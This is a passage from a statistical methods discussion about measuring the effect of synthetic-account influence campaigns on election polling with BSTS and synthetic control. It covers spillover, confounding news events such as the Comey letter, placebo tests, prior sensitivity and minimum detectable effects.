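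Dividing by 0.6 also multiplies any forecast errors by about 1.67. Di Stefano and Mellace consider the correction safe when this factor is below about 1.25. Above that, they prefer a simpler version, which estimates the effect on the suspect series using only clean controls and adds back w times the result. Both versions need some series that the campaign certainly didn't affect, and the analyst has to name the suspect series in advance. Di Stefano and Mellace designed the method for synthetic control, but the same algebra should work for BSTS with fixed coefficients.

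Their example is German reunification, which may have harmed Austria, the country with the largest weight (0.42) in the synthetic West Germany. Ignoring this spillover gives an estimated average loss of $1,570 per person a year in West Germany, and correcting for it gives $1,677. Leaving Austria out raises the estimate to $2,387 but more than doubles the typical error in the pre-period. Dropping a suspect control can thus change the estimate far more than the spillover would have. Nobody knows the true loss, so the example cannot prove that the corrected figure is the best one.

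The correction does not work when the control is the rival's share in a two-candidate race. Both weights are −1, so their product is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Both uncorrected estimates are zero whatever the campaign's effect was, so the effect cannot be recovered from them.

### Testing the controls

One way to check a control is to treat it as the outcome, keep the campaign's start date, and see whether the model reports an effect. Brodersen and colleagues did this with the areas where no ads ran, and Menchetti and Bojinov recommend testing each control for a change at the time of the intervention. A clear break is a good reason to suspect the control, but with polls the absence of a break is very weak evidence that the control is valid.

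Suppose the campaign moves support in a control state by 0.5 points, and that state's polls are as noisy as the invented candidate's. The eight-week average then has a margin of ±2.6 points. The measured shift would fall outside that margin about 7% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no spillover. The control would therefore pass about 93% of the time, even though the spillover lowers the estimated effect by 0.4 points when the control's coefficient is 0.8.

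Predicting each control from the others could make the check more precise, but it can also hide spillover. If the accounts attack the whole party and its support falls by a point in every state, each state will look normal when the model predicts it from the rest. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee avoid this by predicting each control from earlier values only. But if petrol prices jump in the week the attacks begin, their effect on the controls looks like spillover, and the check rejects the controls that the analyst needs to account for petrol prices.

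In simulations, spillover affected 80% of 1,000 possible controls. The check removed nearly all the resulting bias when the noise was small, but it failed when the noise was about as large as the spillover. Averaging five periods at a time fixed this, but it left more time for unrelated events to cause false rejections. *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (2026) leaves to future work a method that would judge fit, validity and spillover together.

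It is more useful to ask how much spillover would change the conclusion. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee's upper limit for the bias is the number of controls times the largest coefficient times the largest spillover. Three controls with coefficients of at most 0.4 and spillovers of at most half a point could shift the estimate by no more than 0.6 points.

With a single control, we can calculate the bias from spillover exactly. The earlier analysis of the attacks on the candidate for governor used her party's average rating in other states as the control, with a coefficient of 0.8, and estimated that she lost 1.2 points. Spillover alone could explain that estimate only if the attacks raised the party's support in the other states by 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. If they instead lowered it by half a point, her true loss was 1.6 points.

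## Can it tell the campaign's effect from that of a news event?

When a news event moves opinion during the post-period, BSTS can remove its effect only if the event also moves the control series, and in the usual proportion. Let τ be the campaign's effect on the target's support, a the event's effect on the target, c the event's effect on the control, and β the control's coefficient. Together, the campaign and the event change the target's support by τ + a, while the model's prediction changes by βc, just as it does with spillover. Subtracting one change from the other gives

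estimated effect = τ + (a − βc)

The part in brackets is error. Suppose the invented candidate's party announces an unpopular fuel tax, which makes her fall 2.0 points and the party fall 1.5 points in other states. With a coefficient of 0.8, the prediction falls by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points. The analyst then wrongly attributes the other 0.8 points of her fall to the synthetic accounts. The table shows this event and some others, for a campaign whose true effect on her is a 1.0-point drop.

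| Event | Effect on her | Effect on the control | Error | Estimated effect of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rises nationally | −1.6 | −2.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Her party announces a fuel tax | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| A newspaper reveals her hidden debt | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Her rival has a scandal | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Her party has a scandal in the other states | 0 | −1.5 | +1.2 | +0.2 |

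Controls account well for the rise in unemployment. As Brodersen and colleagues point out, they can even account for causes that nobody has observed, as long as those causes also affect the control series. But controls from other states don't account for her hidden debt, however many the analyst adds. The last two rows show that an event can also completely hide the damage a campaign does.

More interviews would not help either, because they would measure the −3.0 in the third row more precisely and make the wrong answer look more certain.

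The credible interval offers some protection against mistaking a news event's effect for the campaign's. The candidate's support ordinarily drifts largely because of small events that affect only her, such as a bad interview or a popular local decision. Two years of polls show how much such events usually move her support, and the interval allows for that much movement. Its width would be about right if the campaign's start date had been picked at random, but nobody chooses these dates that way.

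### The operators choose the date

Brodersen and colleagues describe advertising as a planned disturbance of the market, which makes its effects easier to estimate than those of something the analyst did not control. They say their approach avoids the usual problems of observational studies when it is reasonable to assume that the market receiving the ads was chosen at random. Google's experiment did choose it at random. An advertiser might instead schedule its ads for a busy season, but it can tell the analyst that it did.

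Operators of synthetic accounts pick weeks when opinion is likely to move, as Doppelganger did before Hungary's election, and they keep their reasons secret. Suppose the invented candidate's support usually moves about 0.5 points a week, but about 1 point in the last two months of the race. An eight-week analysis without controls would find a nonexistent effect about 20% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

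The error also has a predictable direction if operators react to news. Suppose a scandal lowers a candidate's support by 2 points, and hostile accounts immediately start posting about it and lower her support by another 0.5. BSTS without a suitable control would estimate the campaign's effect as −2.5 points, five times the true effect. If friendly accounts had instead defended her and raised her support by 0.5 points, the estimate would be −1.5, even though the campaign helped her.

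*The Federal Reserve's Response to the Global Financial Crisis* (2023) repeats the common recommendation that researchers draw causal conclusions from a single series only if they introduced the intervention, and otherwise add a control series. That is good advice here, but the analyst must still assume that, without the campaign, the difference between the candidate's support and the control would have stayed on its previous path. A scandal involving only the candidate would violate this assumption, just as it would violate the single-series assumption that her support would have stayed on its previous path.

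### News as a cause and as a result

An obvious remedy is to measure the news and adjust for it. Whether this helps depends on where the news came from.

A real scandal can lower a candidate's support directly and also prompt operators to start posting. The scandal is then a confounder, and the analyst has to adjust for it.

But a campaign can also create news. For example, when synthetic accounts spread a false story and journalists report or debunk it, voters who never saw the posts can hear the story on television. The campaign then affects support partly through news coverage, so adjusting for that coverage removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

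A simple count of news stories mixes those about real events with those the campaign caused. Suppose every 100 negative stories lower the candidate's support by 0.5 points. A real scandal produces 300 stories, which lower it by 1.5 points. The campaign's false claims produce another 200 stories, which lower it by 1.0 point, and it falls another 0.6 points because some voters read the posts directly. She loses 3.1 points in total, of which the campaign caused 1.6.

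| What the analyst adjusts for | Estimated effect of the campaign |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.1 |
| All negative stories | −0.6 |
| Only the stories about the real scandal | −1.6 |

Only the last estimate is right, and it requires sorting the stories by cause, which can be impossible. If the accounts keep a real scandal in the news for an extra week, some of the stories result from both the scandal and the campaign. It helps to count only stories from before the posting began, or only stories about matters the accounts never mentioned, but both counts miss some of what happened afterwards.

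### What the analyst has to assume

*Evaluating Federal Policies Using Bayesian Time Series Models* (Papadogeorgou, Menchetti and colleagues, 2018) sets out these requirements formally. It studies a US programme that cuts payments to hospitals when too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. The programme started everywhere at once, so there were no unaffected regions for comparison.

Let Y¹ₜ be the outcome in period t with the intervention and Y⁰ₜ the outcome without it. The analyst observes Y⁰ₜ before the intervention and Y¹ₜ afterwards, and needs two assumptions to fill in the missing values of Y⁰ₜ:

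1. Before the intervention starts, Y⁰ₜ = Y¹ₜ, so nobody has reacted to it in advance.
2. The intervention does not change the controls, and given the controls and the last m outcomes, the probability distribution of Y⁰ₜ is the same in every period, before and after the start.

To satisfy the first assumption, Papadogeorgou and colleagues dated the programme from March 2010, when Congress passed the law, although the penalties began only in 2012. Hospitals could have changed their behaviour as soon as they knew about the penalties.

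The second assumption lets the model keep using a rule it learned from the pre-period. The outcome can still drift, but it has to drift in the same way as before unless a control explains the change, so Papadogeorgou and colleagues included the poverty rate, which had been rising but began to fall shortly after the law passed. They left out the illnesses of admitted patients because the programme might have changed whom hospitals admitted. A count of news stories about a candidate would be an unsuitable control for the same reason if the campaign generated some of them.

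Nobody can check the second assumption directly, since Y⁰ₜ is missing throughout the post-period. Papadogeorgou and colleagues compared simulated data with the real pre-period data and ran a placebo test with an earlier start date. Such checks can expose a bad model, but a model that passes them can still give a wrong estimate if a scandal breaks in week 106. Papadogeorgou and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot account for unpredictable changes in missing variables or for other causes that coincide with the intervention.

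They estimated that the programme had caused about 84,000 additional heart attack deaths among older Americans by the end of 2015, with an interval from about 3,600 to 163,000. But the programme was one part of the Affordable Care Act, which also changed much else in American health care. If national deaths began to depart from their forecast in March 2010, that alone could not show which part of the law was responsible.

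### Disturbances that started earlier

An event from before the campaign can also distort the estimate if its effect is still fading. Suppose a scandal in week 100 lowers a candidate's support by 4 points, and half of the remaining loss disappears every four weeks. In week 104, just before the attacks begin, she is 2 points down. Without the attacks, she would have been 1 point down on average over the next eight weeks, but a local level model predicts that she will stay 2 points down. If the attacks lower her support by an average of 1 point, they cancel out the recovery, and the estimated effect is zero.

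The analyst could add the scandal to the model, but would have to decide whether its effect is permanent, fades quickly, fades slowly or grows. In *Interrupted Time Series Analysis of Count Data with Nuisance Interruptions*, Stockton, Kahn and colleagues (2026) instead fit a separate model for each plausible shape and combine the forecasts by stacking. The weights are positive or zero, add up to one, and are chosen to give the best combined predictions of later observations from earlier ones. In the example, suppose a model with a permanent loss averaging 2 points gets a weight of 0.3, and a model with a fading loss averaging 1 point gets 0.7. The combined forecast has her down by 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 points on average, which is closer to the truth than the flat forecast.

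Stockton and colleagues developed the method to estimate how Texas's 2021 ban on most abortions after about six weeks affected the number of pregnancies in medical records. The Covid-19 pandemic had started the year before, so they considered 14 shapes for its effect, including no effect, a sudden step, a change of slope, a delayed change, a decaying pulse and a curve that followed the number of cases. Combining these with seven sets of other variables gave 98 models. Across versions of the method, the stacked estimates ranged from about 35,000 to 43,000 additional pregnancies, and the probability of any increase ranged from 76% to 90%. All the 95% intervals included zero. The interval for the lowest estimate was −36,000 to +144,000.

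They also compared stacking with BSTS, run in CausalImpact, on simulated data. Each series had 39 periods, with a disturbance in period 20 and the intervention in period 30. The disturbance was either a simple step or a complicated wave, and its strength was zero, weak or ten times the weak level. The intervention either had an effect or did not, which made 12 settings with 500 simulated series each. Each of the stacked models assumed either no disturbance, a step, a step with a change of slope, or a wave simpler than the simulated one.

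In eight of the settings, the 95% intervals from each method contained the true effect about 95% of the time or more. The table shows the other four settings. Its stacking results come from the version that, like BSTS, forecasts using only pre-intervention data.

| Disturbance | Real effect of the intervention? | BSTS intervals containing the truth | Stacking intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
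| Weak step | Yes | 89% | 93% |
| Strong step | No | 0.4% | 88% |
| Weak wave | No | 40% | 36% |
| Strong wave | Yes | 49% | 93% |

In the second row, BSTS found an effect in almost every series although there was none. Stockton and colleagues reasonably advise caution with BSTS when an earlier disturbance may still matter. But the comparison favoured stacking, because the simulated data came from the same kind of count model that the stacked models used, whereas CausalImpact assumes normally distributed outcomes. The results are also erratic. With a wave and no real effect, BSTS did much worse when the disturbance was weak (40%) than when it was ten times stronger (98%). The simulation is a good reason to model earlier events, but its exact percentages probably have little bearing on polls.

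Stacking cannot separate the effects of a campaign and a news event that begin together. Stockton and colleagues state that this is impossible, and limit the method to disturbances that begin strictly before the intervention. When both begin together, the pre-period contains no information about the news event, and the post-period shows only the sum of the two effects. If a candidate loses 3 points in the week when a scandal and a campaign both begin, the polls fit equally well whether the scandal caused the whole loss, the campaign caused all of it, or the scandal caused 1 point and the campaign 2.

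### The Comey letter

Even a famous event with an exact date can be hard to evaluate. On 28 October 2016, eleven days before the US presidential election, the FBI's director, James Comey, wrote to Congress that the bureau would review new evidence about Hillary Clinton's emails. Clinton's lead over Donald Trump in FiveThirtyEight's forecasting model fell from 5.9 to 2.9 points within a week, according to figures quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Evidence That the Comey Letter Threw the Election Is Overwhelming*. Nate Silver, who ran the site, thought the letter was worth at least one point to Trump and possibly up to four, The Conversation reports.

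However, Clinton's lead was already shrinking. Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues averaged five national tracking polls in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, the polling profession's own inquiry, and found that the letter came about halfway through the decline. Allowing for the days between interviews and publication, they thought the decline might have begun on 22 or 23 October.

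Late publication also made the letter look more damaging than it was. The Upshot's *A 2016 Review* cites its own Florida poll, which had Trump ahead by four points. Interviewing ended the night before the letter, but the poll came out two days after it. Models that used the poll therefore moved towards Trump after the letter, even though none of the respondents had known about it. National polls showed the same thing. Of the 16 that started on or after 23 October and finished before the letter, none had Clinton six points ahead.

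Another possible explanation was the government's announcement, on 24 or 25 October, that health insurance premiums under the Affordable Care Act would rise by an average of 25%. Irizarry (2017), in *Data on the Comey Effect*, concluded that this announcement, if anything, mattered more than the letter. Wang (2016), in *The Comey effect*, concluded the opposite. He calculated Clinton's median lead for each day and found a four-point swing to Trump that coincided with the letter, about half of which lasted. But he had first shifted his whole series three days later, because polls conducted over several days had made the fall appear to start before the letter. This correction was risky because a fall caused by the premium announcement would also have started before the letter.

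Two analyses tried to adjust for other influences. Kennedy and colleagues ran a regression on all the national polls since 1 September, controlling for changes over time and for the pollsters' methods. They found that Clinton's lead immediately fell by about two points, but the drop did not last. Costas Panagopoulos and Aaron Weinschenk, political scientists writing in the Star Tribune, used a time-series model that included the president's approval rating, the economy, the party conventions, the debates and the volume of news about each candidate. They found a small drop that was not statistically significant. However, they had only 130 days of data, and Wang objected that an imprecise enough method can cast doubt on anything. Adjusting for news volume could also have removed some of the effect, because the letter influenced voters mostly through the news.

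A temporary loss of about two points from the lead seems the most plausible of these estimates, because it is based on the most polls and accounts for the earlier decline. But Courtney Kennedy, who led the inquiry, said it was "not knowable" whether the letter had made the decline worse or stopped a recovery (Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2017)).

BSTS would not have settled the argument. The letter was national news, so no group of American voters could have served as an unaffected control. Without one, the estimate would have depended on how the model handled the trend. A local level model fitted up to 27 October would have forecast that Clinton's lead would stay about the same, and attributed the rest of the slide to the letter. A model with a slope could have forecast that the slide would continue, and estimated no effect.

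The effect of a posting campaign is still harder to isolate. Kennedy and colleagues distinguish one-time events like the letter from fake news and Russian interference, which built up gradually, and doubt that polls alone can measure the effect of such diffuse influences. Even when an influence operation has a clear date, other news that day may make its effect impossible to isolate. On 7 October 2016, WikiLeaks began publishing emails that hackers had stolen from Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, and the Washington Post released a recording of Trump boasting about groping women. No analysis of national polls from that week can separate the effects of the two.

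### Event indicators and short windows

An event indicator is a variable that equals zero before an event and one afterwards. Its coefficient is the estimated effect of the event. CausalImpact cannot use an indicator for an event in the post-period, because the indicator is zero throughout the pre-period and the model has no data to estimate the coefficient.

A model fitted to the whole series can include indicators for both the campaign and the event, but it can separate their effects only if the two start at different times. If the scandal breaks in the same week that the attacks on the invented candidate begin, the two indicators are identical. Suppose instead that it breaks two weeks later. Only the two polls in between show the effect of the attacks alone, and with the variances used earlier and no controls, the margin on that effect is about ±2.9 points.

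There are also too many events to estimate separately. Kennedy and colleagues list the major events of the 2016 race, 12 of which fell in the last eight weeks. An analyst with one poll a week would have to estimate the effects of those 12 events, plus the campaign's effect, from eight polls.

The analyst could instead estimate the scandal's effect from similar events. If comparable scandals have lowered other candidates' support by 2 points, give or take 2, an observed loss of 3 points leaves about 1 point to attribute to the campaign. But the uncertainty about the scandal adds to that of the forecast, and the margin of error grows from ±2.6 to ±3.3 points. This approach also assumes that the scandal was typical, which is doubtful if the operators chose it because it was unusually damaging.

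Shortening the post-period leaves less time for other events and need not lose much precision. For the invented candidate, an average over four weeks has the same ±2.6 margin as an average over eight, because there are fewer polls but her support has less time to drift. The margin is ±2.9 at two weeks and ±3.6 for a single poll. Four weeks is therefore better than eight if the campaign works quickly, but a short window misses most of an effect that builds up slowly. Panagopoulos and Weinschenk also looked at just the three days after Comey's letter, but many polls take longer than that to conduct.

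### Repeated starts and takedowns

Studying several campaigns is more promising. Suppose the same operators attack one candidate in each of ten states, starting on different dates. A scandal in one state should not affect the other nine, and states where the attacks have not started yet can serve as controls. If the ten estimates are independent and each has a margin of ±2.6 points, their average has a margin of ±0.8.

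Averaging across campaigns removes the error from news events that coincide with them by chance, but not the error from events the operators timed them around. If the operators started four of the ten campaigns right after a scandal that cost the candidate 2 points, the average is wrong by 0.8 points, and a hundred campaigns timed the same way would give the same error. The starts also have to be far enough apart. Papadogeorgou and colleagues note that comparisons with control units can help to separate overlapping policies, but not if governments introduce them in quick succession. Because the result is an average for all ten campaigns, it cannot show whether the posts decided any particular race.

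A takedown provides a second date, which the operators did not choose. If support falls when the accounts start posting and recovers when the platform removes them, unrelated news would have to coincide with both dates to explain the pattern. If the chance of an unrelated event of the right size and direction were one in ten at each date, and the two were independent, the chance of both would be one in a hundred. A recovery that begins within days of an unannounced takedown would be some of the best evidence available from polls.

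However, if support did not recover, that would mean little, because voters may stay persuaded and platforms often leave many of the accounts in place. A recovery can also be misleading, because the damage from most scandals fades and support may return at about the time of the takedown anyway. Platforms may also act because an election is near. If the platform announces the takedown, news that foreigners were attacking the candidate could win her sympathy, and the analyst would mistake the resulting rise in support for the end of the campaign's effect.

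On 6 November Comey announced that the emails justified no new action against Clinton, but that was two days before the election, which left almost no time to measure a recovery. Interruptions to the campaign that are unrelated to politics in the target country, such as public holidays in the operators' own country, avoid some of these problems but are usually short.

### Comparing voters by exposure

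If the posts caused a fall in support, the fall should be larger among people who saw more of them. The analyst could compare users of the platform with non-users, or towns where the accounts had many real followers with towns where they had few. A news event that affects both groups equally cancels out in the comparison.

Heavy users of social media see more real news there as well as more synthetic posts. If a scandal cost the candidate 2.5 points among the platform's users and 1.5 among everyone else, the comparison would show a one-point effect of exposure even if the synthetic accounts had no effect. Brodersen and colleagues mention a similar problem in advertising, called activity bias. People who are more active online see more ads and also visit more websites, whether or not the ads work. On the day of a scandal, people may spend longer on the platform, see more synthetic posts and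 hear more about the scandal.

Comparing platform users with people who never use it is better at ruling out a campaign effect than at confirming one. If support falls by 3 points in both groups, the posts probably had little direct effect. But each poll includes so few non-users that the analyst would have to combine many polls to distinguish a 3-point fall from no change.

### How large would the event have to be?

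When nothing can separate the two effects, the analyst can at least calculate how large an unmodelled event would have to be to explain the result. Setting the campaign's effect to zero in the formula gives

event's effect on the target = estimated effect + β × event's effect on the control

Suppose BSTS estimates that the attacks lowered the candidate's support by 4.0 points, with an interval from −6.2 to −1.8, and that the control, her party's support in other states, has a coefficient of 0.8. An event that affected only her would have to lower her support by 4.0 points to account for the whole estimate. If the event also lowered her party's support in other states by 1 point, it would have to lower hers by 4.8, because the control already accounts for 0.8 points. But an event that affected only her would bring zero into the interval if it lowered her support by just 1.8 points, and that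 is the more useful figure to report.

The analyst then has to judge whether such an event took place. Ideally, people who have not seen the polls would list the news of those weeks and rate how damaging each story was. The Comey letter gives a rough sense of scale. A change of two to four points in Clinton's lead corresponds to one or two points of support, if Trump gained what Clinton lost. Most news has a smaller effect. To explain a loss of 4 points, a state politician's scandal would have to do more damage than one of the most heavily covered stories of 2016, but a single bad news story could easily explain an estimated loss of 1 point.

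## How often does it raise false alarms, and how small an effect can it detect?

Even if no scandal breaks, the controls are clean and every respondent is a real person, the candidate's support will still vary from week to week. A BSTS analysis can therefore report an effect when the campaign had none, which is a false alarm, or miss a real one. If the analyst reports an effect whenever the 95% credible interval excludes zero, and the model is right, about 5% of analyses of campaigns that had no effect should end in a false alarm. The chance of finding a real effect, called power, depends on the effect's size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest one that the analysis would find 80% of the time.

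Researchers can't count false alarms or missed effects in real campaigns, because nobody knows the true effects. Instead, they simulate data or run the analysis on times and places where they know there was no campaign.

### A test that suited the model

Brodersen and colleagues simulated 18 months of daily data, with an intervention after the first 12. Each series combined a drifting level, random noise and two controls shaped like regular waves, whose coefficients also drifted slightly. To create an effect, they raised every value after the intervention began by a fixed percentage. They ran 256 simulations for each effect size and counted how often the 95% interval for the cumulative effect excluded zero.

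The method missed a 1% lift about 90% of the time and found a 25% lift in most cases. For a candidate at 50%, those lifts would be half a point and 12.5 points. This conversion is rough, because detection depends on the size of the effect relative to the drift and the noise. Still, a one-point loss for that candidate is a 2% change, close to the 1% lift that the method usually missed.

With a 10% lift, the intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time, however long the intervention lasted. This good coverage mainly shows that the software works, because the model had the same structure as the process that generated the data and used the right two controls, measured without error.

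Brodersen and colleagues also tested what happens when the match breaks, by tripling the size of the daily changes in the coefficients ninety days after the intervention began. The estimates became considerably less accurate. A break like this can't be predicted from the pre-period data. Such breaks are likely in elections, since many voters ignore a race until its last two months, and two states whose polls have moved together until then may diverge.

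The simulations and the analysis of the Google advertisement both used a prior that put the typical step of the local level at 10% of the outcome's standard deviation. The CausalImpact package defaults to 1%, so the good coverage was obtained with a setting that users get only if they change the default.

### The default prior

The November 2026 version of *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis*, by Waken and colleagues, tests the default directly. It proposes a new model for medical data and compares that model with CausalImpact in an appendix. Each simulated dataset contained nine related series of 60 time points, with an interruption at point 41. All nine series shared a random walk with a typical step of 0.30, and each also had some drift of its own. Every observation had noise with a standard deviation of 1. In 300 of the datasets, the interruption had no effect.

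With its default prior, CausalImpact detected an overall effect in 73% of those 300 datasets. When Waken and colleagues set the prior using the size of the drift estimated from each series' pre-period, false alarms fell to 20%. Their own model and a simpler version of it each raised false alarms in 2.3% of the datasets.

For these figures, Waken and colleagues fitted CausalImpact to each series alone, and they describe no control series. According to the package's manual, the default setting is meant for series in which the controls leave little movement unexplained, and the simulated data were nothing like that. The data also came from the kind of random walk that the competing models assume.

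The 73% also refers to the average of the nine series. Averaging removes most of the noise but none of the shared drift, so the averaged series drifts far more, relative to its noise, than polls do. The individual series are a better guide because their typical step was about 0.35 times the noise, close to the invented candidate's ratio of 0.32 (0.5 divided by 1.58). For the individual series, the default intervals contained the true effect 32% to 36% of the time, and the intervals with the scaled prior contained it 71% to 73% of the time. CausalImpact fits its model only to the pre-period, so its intervals miss the true effect equally often whether or not that effect is zero. The default would therefore raise a false alarm in about two thirds of analyses of series like these.

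The models with few false alarms also had little power to detect real effects. In the simulations with the strongest effects, the true overall effect averaged about 0.6, or twice the typical step of the shared drift, and these models detected it only 6% to 10% of the time.

### Why too little drift means too many alarms

If the prior allows almost no drift, the model gives year-old polls nearly as much weight as last week's, so its estimate of the candidate's current support is out of date. It also simulates futures in which her support barely moves, so the interval around that estimate is too narrow.

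The table shows the size of the problem for the invented candidate, whose support actually drifts by 0.5 points a week. It assumes that there are no controls, the analyst knows the polling error, and the model fixes the weekly step at the value in the first column.

| Typical weekly step in the model | Reported margin on the eight-week average | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 points (CausalImpact's default guess) | ±1.2 points | 67% |
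| 0.25 points (the manual's "safer option") | ±1.8 points | 19% |
| 0.5 points (the truth) | ±2.6 points | 5% |
| 1 point | ±4.2 points | 0.3% |

The real package adjusts the step as it learns from the data, so it should do somewhat better than the first row. But simulations by Waken and colleagues, in which the package could adjust the step, produced nearly the same rate. The manual says the second row's setting may give unrealistically wide intervals, but for this candidate they would still be too narrow.

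Menchetti and Bojinov saw the same fault in their simulations. Intervals from the correct model widened as the forecast reached further ahead, while intervals from the model without a trend stayed the same width and contained the true value too rarely. An interval that hardly widens over eight weeks of polling is a warning sign.

Two years of polls reveal little about drift, so they may not correct a bad prior. Suppose good controls reduce the candidate's unexplained drift to 0.3 points a week. By a rough calculation, 104 weekly polls would be compatible with anything from no drift to about 0.45 points a week, even if the analyst knew the polling error exactly, because most of the movement from one poll to the next is sampling error. Waken and colleagues had this problem when they estimated the drift from 40 data points. For nearly 40% of the individual series, the estimate fell to the lowest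 value they allowed, which was the package's default. That probably explains many of the false alarms that remained.

The result therefore depends heavily on the prior, so an analyst should show it under several priors. If an effect appears with a step of 0.1 points but disappears with a step of 0.4, the poll data are not enough to establish it.

### Placebo tests

A placebo test applies the same analysis to a date or place with no campaign. Any effect it finds is a false alarm.

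In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) studied the fact-checking notes that X attaches to misleading posts. They used posts that never received a note to build a synthetic control for each post that did. As a placebo in time, they pretended that every note had appeared an hour earlier than it did, and correctly found no effect in the hour before the real notes appeared. This test is informative because it averages over 6,757 posts with notes, whereas the governor's race supplies only one series.

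A single placebo date for one candidate says almost nothing, since even a method with a 30% false-alarm rate would pass 70% of the time. The analyst needs many placebo dates, and the false-alarm rate is then

false-alarm rate = placebo analyses whose interval excludes zero / all placebo analyses

If each analysis needs at least 52 weeks of polls to fit the model and 8 weeks to measure the effect, the invented candidate's 104 weeks have room for only six placebo periods that don't overlap. Finding no false alarms in those six would rule out false-alarm rates above about 40%, but a rate of 20% would still produce six clean results about a quarter of the time. Moving the start one week at a time gives 45 placebo periods, but neighbouring periods share seven of their eight polls, so they amount to far fewer than 45 independent tests.

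The analyst can also run placebo tests in states where the accounts posted nothing. Ten such states with six periods each give 60 analyses, and at the intended 5% false alarm rate, three of them should raise an alarm. Twelve alarms would be strong evidence that the intervals are too narrow. However, the states share national swings, so the 60 analyses provide less information than 60 independent ones would.

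The choice of periods matters as much as their number. Operators pick eventful weeks, so testing on quiet weeks in an off year will make false alarms look rarer than they are. The same stage of earlier races is a better test. But if one of those races had a campaign that nobody detected, a correct alarm would be counted as false, which would overstate the false-alarm rate.

The analyst can also use placebos to judge the result without relying on the model's interval, by ranking the campaign's estimated effect among the placebo estimates from other states, ignoring signs. If the campaign had no effect, the targeted state would still have the largest of 11 estimates with probability 1 in 11, or 9%. That is the strongest result ten control states can give, and reaching 5% takes at least 19. The calculation also assumes that every state was equally likely to be the target. In *Assessing the Sensitivity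 of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error*, Ferguson and Ross (2020) call this assumption "admittedly unrealistic" in the studies that use it, and it is wrong for operators who look for close races.

Ferguson and Ross suggest an interpretation that doesn't require random assignment. They ask how badly the method would have to mispredict the target for the true effect to be zero, then compare that error with the method's errors for the controls. Suppose the estimate for the candidate is −2.0 points, and seven of the ten placebo errors are clearly smaller than that. An effect of zero is then plausible only if her state was about as hard to predict as the three controls with the largest errors. The analyst can argue about whether it was, which is more honest than reporting a probability that assumes random assignment when there was none.

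They acknowledge that their method gives researchers a lot of freedom in choosing the controls, and that leaving out a few states can change both the estimate and the errors used to judge it. An analyst should therefore list the states before seeing the results.

### False alarms in other methods

Synthetic control and its relatives have the same problem. Ferguson and Ross reanalysed data from the study of California's 1989 tobacco programme, using the method to predict cigarette sales in states that had no such programme. For both Virginia and Delaware, the synthetic version followed real sales closely before 1989 but predicted sales in 2000 badly. For Virginia, another mixture of states would have predicted 2000 perfectly while fitting the earlier years only slightly worse, but a researcher would have had no reason to prefer it based on the earlier data. A close fit in the pre-period is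 therefore weaker evidence than it looks on a chart.

*Undocumented Behavior in the gsynth R package* (Green and Aronow, 2026) describes a more alarming case. Many political scientists use gsynth to compare places over time. It finds patterns that the places share and uses them to predict what would have happened without a policy. Until December 2025, when users combined two particular options, the package estimated uncertainty from the model's errors on the data used to fit it, when it should have used errors in predicting other data. If a model was flexible enough to fit the past almost perfectly, its predictions would therefore appear to have almost no uncertainty.

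Green and Aronow first showed this with pure noise. The package found seven shared patterns where there were none, and these explained 99.7% of the variation. It then estimated an effect of 0.09 with a standard error of 0.006, although the true effect was zero.

They then used real data on 16 measures of economic conditions, crime and opinion in US states. For each measure, they picked five states at random, pretended that a policy had begun there, and repeated this 200 times. The 95% intervals contained the true effect of zero only 49.1% of the time on average, and for some measures nearly every imaginary policy had a "significant" effect. On the same data, the intervals from two standard alternatives contained zero more than 90% of the time in nearly every case.

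Three papers in the *American Political Science Review* had used the faulty combination. One of them reported that the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision, which struck down bans on corporate spending in election campaigns, had lowered corporate tax rates by about 4% in the affected states. When Green and Aronow restored the missing step, the standard error grew by 67% and the effect was no longer significant. Most of the findings they reanalysed in the three papers also lost significance, and none remained significant under the method that the package now recommends. Xu, whose 2017 article introduced this kind of model to political science, acknowledged the programming error but doubts that restoring the step is enough to make the intervals valid.

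CausalImpact's default is a documented choice and the gsynth error was a bug, but both produced narrow intervals around plausible numbers, and peer reviewers would have had no reason to object. Green and Aronow found the gsynth error by examining the package's code, then used placebo tests to show how much it mattered in real data. Researchers could use archived state polls to run the same kind of test on BSTS, with imaginary campaigns in hundreds of past races. They should do this before using the method on a real campaign.

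### The minimum detectable effect

Even a perfectly calibrated model can detect only effects that stand out from the uncertainty. For the interval to exclude zero, the estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of exactly that size would fall short half the time, because luck pushes the estimate down as often as up. To succeed 80% of the time, the effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

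minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(starting level + later drift + sampling noise)

Brodersen and colleagues propose a simpler power analysis, in which the analyst pretends that the campaign started at some past date and finds the smallest effect that would have fallen outside the 95% interval. This is a good way to estimate the uncertainty from real data. But an effect of that size has only a 50% chance of detection, so the analyst has to multiply it by 2.8/1.96, or about 1.43, to reach the 80% standard.

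The three terms under the square root are variances. For the invented candidate and an eight-week average, they are as follows, where d is the weekly drift that the controls leave unexplained and s² is the sampling variance of a week's polls combined.

- **Starting level:** the uncertainty about her support in week 104. After two years of polling it settles at (√(d⁴ + 4d²s²) − d²) / 2.
- **Later drift:** the uncertainty about where her support would have gone without the campaign. A random step in the first week affects all eight weeks, a step in the second week affects seven, and so on, which adds up to d² × (8² + 7² + … + 1²) / 8², or 3.19 × d².
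- **Sampling noise:** the error in the new polls. One poll of 1,000 people has a variance of 2.5, so the average of eight has a variance of 0.31.

The table assumes that the analyst knows all the variances and that the controls contain no error.

| Weekly drift left after controls | Polls per week | Starting level | Later drift | Sampling noise | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
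| 0.5 points (no controls) | 1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 3.7 points |
| 0.5 points (no controls) | 5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 3.0 points |
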